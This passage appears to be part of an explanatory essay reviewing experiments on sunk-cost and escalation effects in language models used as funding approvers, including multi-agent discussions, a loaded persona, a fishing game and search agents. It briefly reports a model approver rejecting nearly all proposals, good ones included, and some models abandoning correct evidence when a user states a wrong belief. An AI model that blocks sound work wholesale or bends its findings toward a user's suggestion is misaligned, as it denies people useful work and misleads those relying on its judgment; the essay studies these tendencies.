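The other advisory results are hard to interpret because Barkett and colleagues describe the same percentages both as support for the executive's plan and as support for escalation. If the percentages measure support for the plan, the model also rejected 87 percent of proposals to move money away from a failing division and 94 percent of proposals to reinvest in a successful one. An approver that refuses almost everything avoids escalation but also blocks good projects.

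### Two models and a loaded persona

In 500 trials, two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about what to do after a bad outcome before the final decision was made. When the instructions described them as peers who would decide jointly, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2 percent). When one was the decision-maker and the other only an adviser, they escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2 percent).

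The amount of money involved in these decisions is unclear. Barkett and colleagues report that the consumer division received an average share of 0.462 in the trials with a decision-maker and 0.992 in those with peers, but 0.487 overall. Those group averages would imply an overall share of about 0.73. The group averages are also identical to the escalation rates, so the researchers probably entered the rates in the wrong column. The escalation counts are more credible, since a standard test on them reproduces the published statistic of 174.77.

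The paper also does not clearly define escalation for these trials. If it means giving the failing division more than half the money, o4-mini never escalated when it had made the first choice and decided alone, because it gave at most $8 million of the $20 million after bad results. Both kinds of discussion would then have made the decisions much worse. But the trials involved only one model talking to itself. Two different models, or a reviewer told to find faults, might behave differently.

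In the last 2,000 trials, the researchers gave o4-mini the role of a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and held stock options tied to that division. The model gave the division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget.

No control group received the same figures without the persona, so the experiment cannot show how much the persona changed the decision. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split, but a model without the persona might not have chosen an even split. The stock options also gave the executive a financial reason to support the division in the future. Like LILCO at Shoreham, such an executive could make a decision that is bad for the organisation even without a sunk-cost effect.

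The distribution of the answers raises another doubt. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 percent, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60 percent, so at least about half the answers were one of those two figures. In dollars, they are $32.305 million and $41.8 million, and the first is an oddly precise sum to choose so often. The scoring may have picked up numbers that were not the model's decisions, or the model may have repeated the same answer many times. Either way, the 2,000 trials provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent decisions would.

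### When the task states that stopping is better

Earlier tests produced scattered evidence of sunk-cost effects in models. *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 chose to stay at a losing casino table, partly because it had already invested $500 in chips. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested escalation by telling models that they or someone else had made a questionable decision, then asking whether they would change it. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included sunk-cost questions in tests of three older models but pooled them with questions about three other biases, so the average does not show how strong the sunk-cost effect was.

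Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Bose compared the model's willingness to continue a project with and without a sentence about past investment. The study used both textbook and newly invented projects, sometimes told the model which psychological effect was being tested, and sometimes gave it an agreeable or sceptical personality. The sentence made no difference in nine of the twelve resulting conditions and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the other three.

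This is good evidence that mentioning past spending is not enough to make the model continue. But the descriptions also said that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model could answer correctly just by following that information. The results also suggest that the model almost never continued in either case. If so, the test had little chance of detecting a weak effect that matters only in closer decisions.

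### When the model has to work it out

Molinaro and colleagues gave models a harder task, a fishing game originally designed to study why people persist too long. In each of 300 rounds, the player chooses one of three quantities of crab, octopus or fish. A net can hold only one kind of animal and earns a point only when full. Switching to another kind empties it.

Suppose a net that can hold 33 animals already contains 20 crabs. If the crab offer falls to 2 a round and the fish offer rises to 8, finishing with crabs takes seven more rounds, while starting again with fish takes five. The player should switch if the offers are likely to stay near those levels, even though the net is more than half full. Progress matters in this game because it reduces the remaining work, so the researchers used a computer model to calculate when switching was worthwhile.

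Each player's persistence score was how large the advantage of switching had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to stay. The best possible player would score zero. People averaged 3.2, Qwen3 32B 2.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.5, and neither model differed clearly from people. GPT-5 persisted more, with a score of 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained on human psychology experiments, switched too readily.

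Persistence did not always greatly reduce the number of nets filled. GPT-5 filled 36.7 on average, compared with 38.6 for people. Qwen3 persisted about as much as people but filled only 34.1, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched.

These scores do not show why the models persisted. A player may be reluctant to waste the animals in the net, want to finish because the net is nearly full, or plan badly. Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in their main experiment, and if they used the same setting for this game, GPT-5 may have planned worse than it can. They also could not rule out that Gemini's training data included the published human data.

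Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied persistence in agents searching for the answer to a question. They gave each agent a record of ten earlier steps, spent either following a trail that did not lead to the answer or looking at irrelevant documents. The two kinds of record were similar in form and length. The agent then had up to 12 more actions to find the answer.

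Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to switch to a productive search after the dead-end record. For Qwen3-Next, the switching rate fell from 87 to 23.5 percent. For the other seven, it fell by 4 to 17 percentage points, so they still switched in most cases.

This persistence may not be a sunk-cost effect. The agent can use the names and documents it has already found to decide what to search for next, even if it gives no weight to the effort already spent. In a separate comparison, describing the same earlier work as the agent's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference, which counts against self-justification as the cause.

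The finding also casts doubt on using a fresh copy of a model as a new approver. New bank executives judged bad loans more strictly, partly because they could blame somebody else for them. A model that reads the same misleading record might still continue the same course of action, even if it is told that somebody else wrote the record. Giving the new copy only the current evidence and the remaining choices might help more, though Xiao and Yu did not test models as approvers.

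| Study | Decision | Information about stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues, one model | Divide money between two divisions | Financial results, but not the return on new money | Large cuts to the failing division |
| Bose | Continue or abandon a project | A statement that abandoning was more cost-effective | No sunk-cost effect |
| Molinaro and colleagues | Fill the current net or start again | Offers that the model had to compare | Some models persisted as much as people or more |
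| Xiao and Yu | Follow an old trail or search elsewhere | No warning that the trail was a dead end | Eight of nine models switched less often |

Models seem to stop most readily when the task makes it obvious that they should. Similarly, people in some experiments took longer to quit when results were noisy. But the AI studies also used different models, so the tasks may not explain all of the difference. Running the same models on all four tasks would help settle this.

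### A perfectly unbiased approver can still pay too much

Someone making a real funding request is unlikely to state that stopping would be more cost-effective. They will usually argue for continuing, and their cost forecast may be too low. An approver that avoids the sunk-cost effect but believes this forecast will still approve all eight instalments of the first section's invented project and lose $60 million. Bose showed that a model could ignore past spending when the project's prospects were clearly stated, but did not test whether the model would question a false statement of those prospects.

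Another part of the same study suggests that it might not. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number someone has just seen, by giving it an arbitrary figure and asking it to estimate a quantity. When the model knew the answer from general knowledge, the figure had no effect. When the quantity was invented, the model's estimates moved by 90 to 101 percent of any change in the figure, compared with about 49 percent for people.

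Bose points out that relying on the only available number may be reasonable, but an approver's only number may come from the requester. If a model treats cost forecasts in the same way, cutting the forecast from 160 to 80 without changing the work would lower the model's own estimate by about 76. For a project worth 100, that could turn a refusal into an approval.

A model that can search for evidence may do better, but the requester's claim can also influence the search. Xiao and Yu asked models factual questions and sometimes added a sentence saying that the user believed a particular wrong answer but was not sure. The added sentence reduced accuracy by more than 40 percentage points for two versions of GPT-5.6, mostly because they found less of the evidence against the user's suggestion. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no clear loss of accuracy.

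Instructions to look for contrary evidence helped some models but not others. They raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points and lowered MiniMax M2.5's by about 10, even though MiniMax opened contrary evidence more often. An organisation therefore cannot assume that telling an approver to be sceptical will improve its decisions.

Before using a model as an approver, an organization could test it on the records of a finished project whose true cost is known. The requester would forecast a cost of 80 in one version of the records and 160 in another, with everything else unchanged. If the model's own estimate follows the forecast each time, the model does not provide an independent check, even if it gives no weight to sunk costs.
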